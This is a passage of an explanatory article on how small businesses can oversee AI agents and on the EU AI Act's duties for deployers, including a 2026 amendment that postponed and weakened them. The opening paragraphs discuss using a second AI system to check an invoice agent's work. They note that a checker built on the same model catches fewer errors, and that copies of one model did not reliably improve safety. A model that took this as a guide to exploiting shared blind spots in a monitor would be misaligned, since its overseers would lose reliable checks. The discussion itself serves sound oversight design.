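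**Another AI system** could check every invoice at very little cost. If the agent gets 2% of the year's 520 invoices wrong, that is about 10 errors. A checking system that catches 90% of them and wrongly questions 5% of the correct invoices would send about 35 invoices to the bookkeeper. Reviewing them would take less than 5 hours a year, compared with 69 hours for all 520. The system would miss about one error.

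This depends on the two systems making different mistakes. If the checking system uses the same model and catches only half of the errors, about five get through, and the bookkeeper, who still receives about 31 invoices, notices little difference. In the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, reviews by copies of the same model didn't reliably improve safety. The firm should test the checking system with deliberately wrong invoices before trusting it.

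No one on the list can do the whole job well. The counter maker could sensibly have its owner set permissions, its bookkeeper review large invoices and anything a second AI system flags, and an IT provider test the backups twice a year. The vendor's limits should block or delay any action the firm couldn't undo.

### What EU law requires of businesses that use AI

The EU's AI Act puts duties on "deployers", which the German engineering association VDE explains are people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, except for private purposes. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, education and credit scoring. An agent that ranks applicants for a job as a fitter would probably count as high-risk, while one that enters invoices almost certainly would not.

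Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the official text of these duties, a business that uses a high-risk system has to:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- suspend the system if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities
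- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work, and inform people when it helps to make decisions about them

The article doesn't exempt small firms, but it lets each business organise its own staff. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that an organisation chart doesn't demonstrate oversight. It would expect a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a rule for when to intervene, a route for passing on problems, and a record of what happened. A firm of 15 people could probably fit most of that on one page.

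These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as toys and lifts, they will start on 2 August 2028. Machinery, including industrial robots, will get equivalent requirements under its own legislation by the same day.

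The amendment also weakened a duty that covers users of ordinary AI systems, including the invoice agent. Businesses previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop it, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

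Most of the EU AI Act's relief for small and medium-sized firms helps those that make high-risk systems. These firms can use a simpler form for technical documentation and a simpler quality management system, and they have priority in official test programmes. Small firms that only use AI get less relief, and their duties under Article 26 are the same as those of larger firms. The Commission must pay particular attention to their needs in its guidance, and authorities must consider their economic viability when setting penalties.

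High-risk systems first sold before the new deadline are also generally exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, whatever the size of the business using them. A firm could apparently buy an unchanged recruitment tool in 2029 and still have none of these duties. The exemption's effect depends on how often suppliers redesign their software and which changes the authorities consider significant.

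### Whether small users should be exempt

Exempting small firms from the legal duties of AI users would leave out the businesses that probably have the least oversight. A job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects loses as much at a firm with 15 employees as at one with 5,000. The larger firm is also more likely to have lawyers and auditors who would look for such errors even if no law required it.

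One objection to full duties is that they would stop small firms from using AI. ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know as the AI Omnibus Enters* (2026) argues that postponing the deadline doesn't reduce the cost of complying. ACT, which represents small technology companies, cites Commission estimates of hundreds of thousands of euros for one high-risk product. But those estimates are for making a product comply with the law, not for using one. The European Union gives a more relevant reason in the amendment itself, citing evidence that the literacy duty particularly burdened smaller businesses.

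American evidence also gives the reply some support. *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) reports that small firms interested in AI named policy and regulatory limits among their barriers in a 2024 survey. In Europe's industry data for 2025, however, concern about the law was no longer associated with lower AI use. Those data are inconclusive because the duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect.

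Fixed duties could make AI unprofitable for a small user. Suppose complying takes 40 hours a year, and an AI system that screens job applications saves 5 hours per hire. An employer that hires two people a year would lose 30 hours by using the system, while one that hires 400 would save 1,960. But even without the duties, the small employer would save only 10 hours, so it gives up little by reading the applications itself. The argument against fixed duties is stronger for a small business that would use the system often.

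A small business can affect many people. A recruitment agency with six employees might screen 5,000 applicants a year, far more than a factory with 500 employees that rarely hires. An exemption based on headcount would cover the agency but not the factory. Oversight duties would match the possible harm more closely if they depended on how many people an AI system affects and what it can do without approval.

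Lawmakers could also reduce the burden by requiring vendors to build in logs, narrow permissions and an easy way to stop the system. A vendor can spread the cost of these features over thousands of customers. The small firm would still have to name someone who understands the work and has time to check it.
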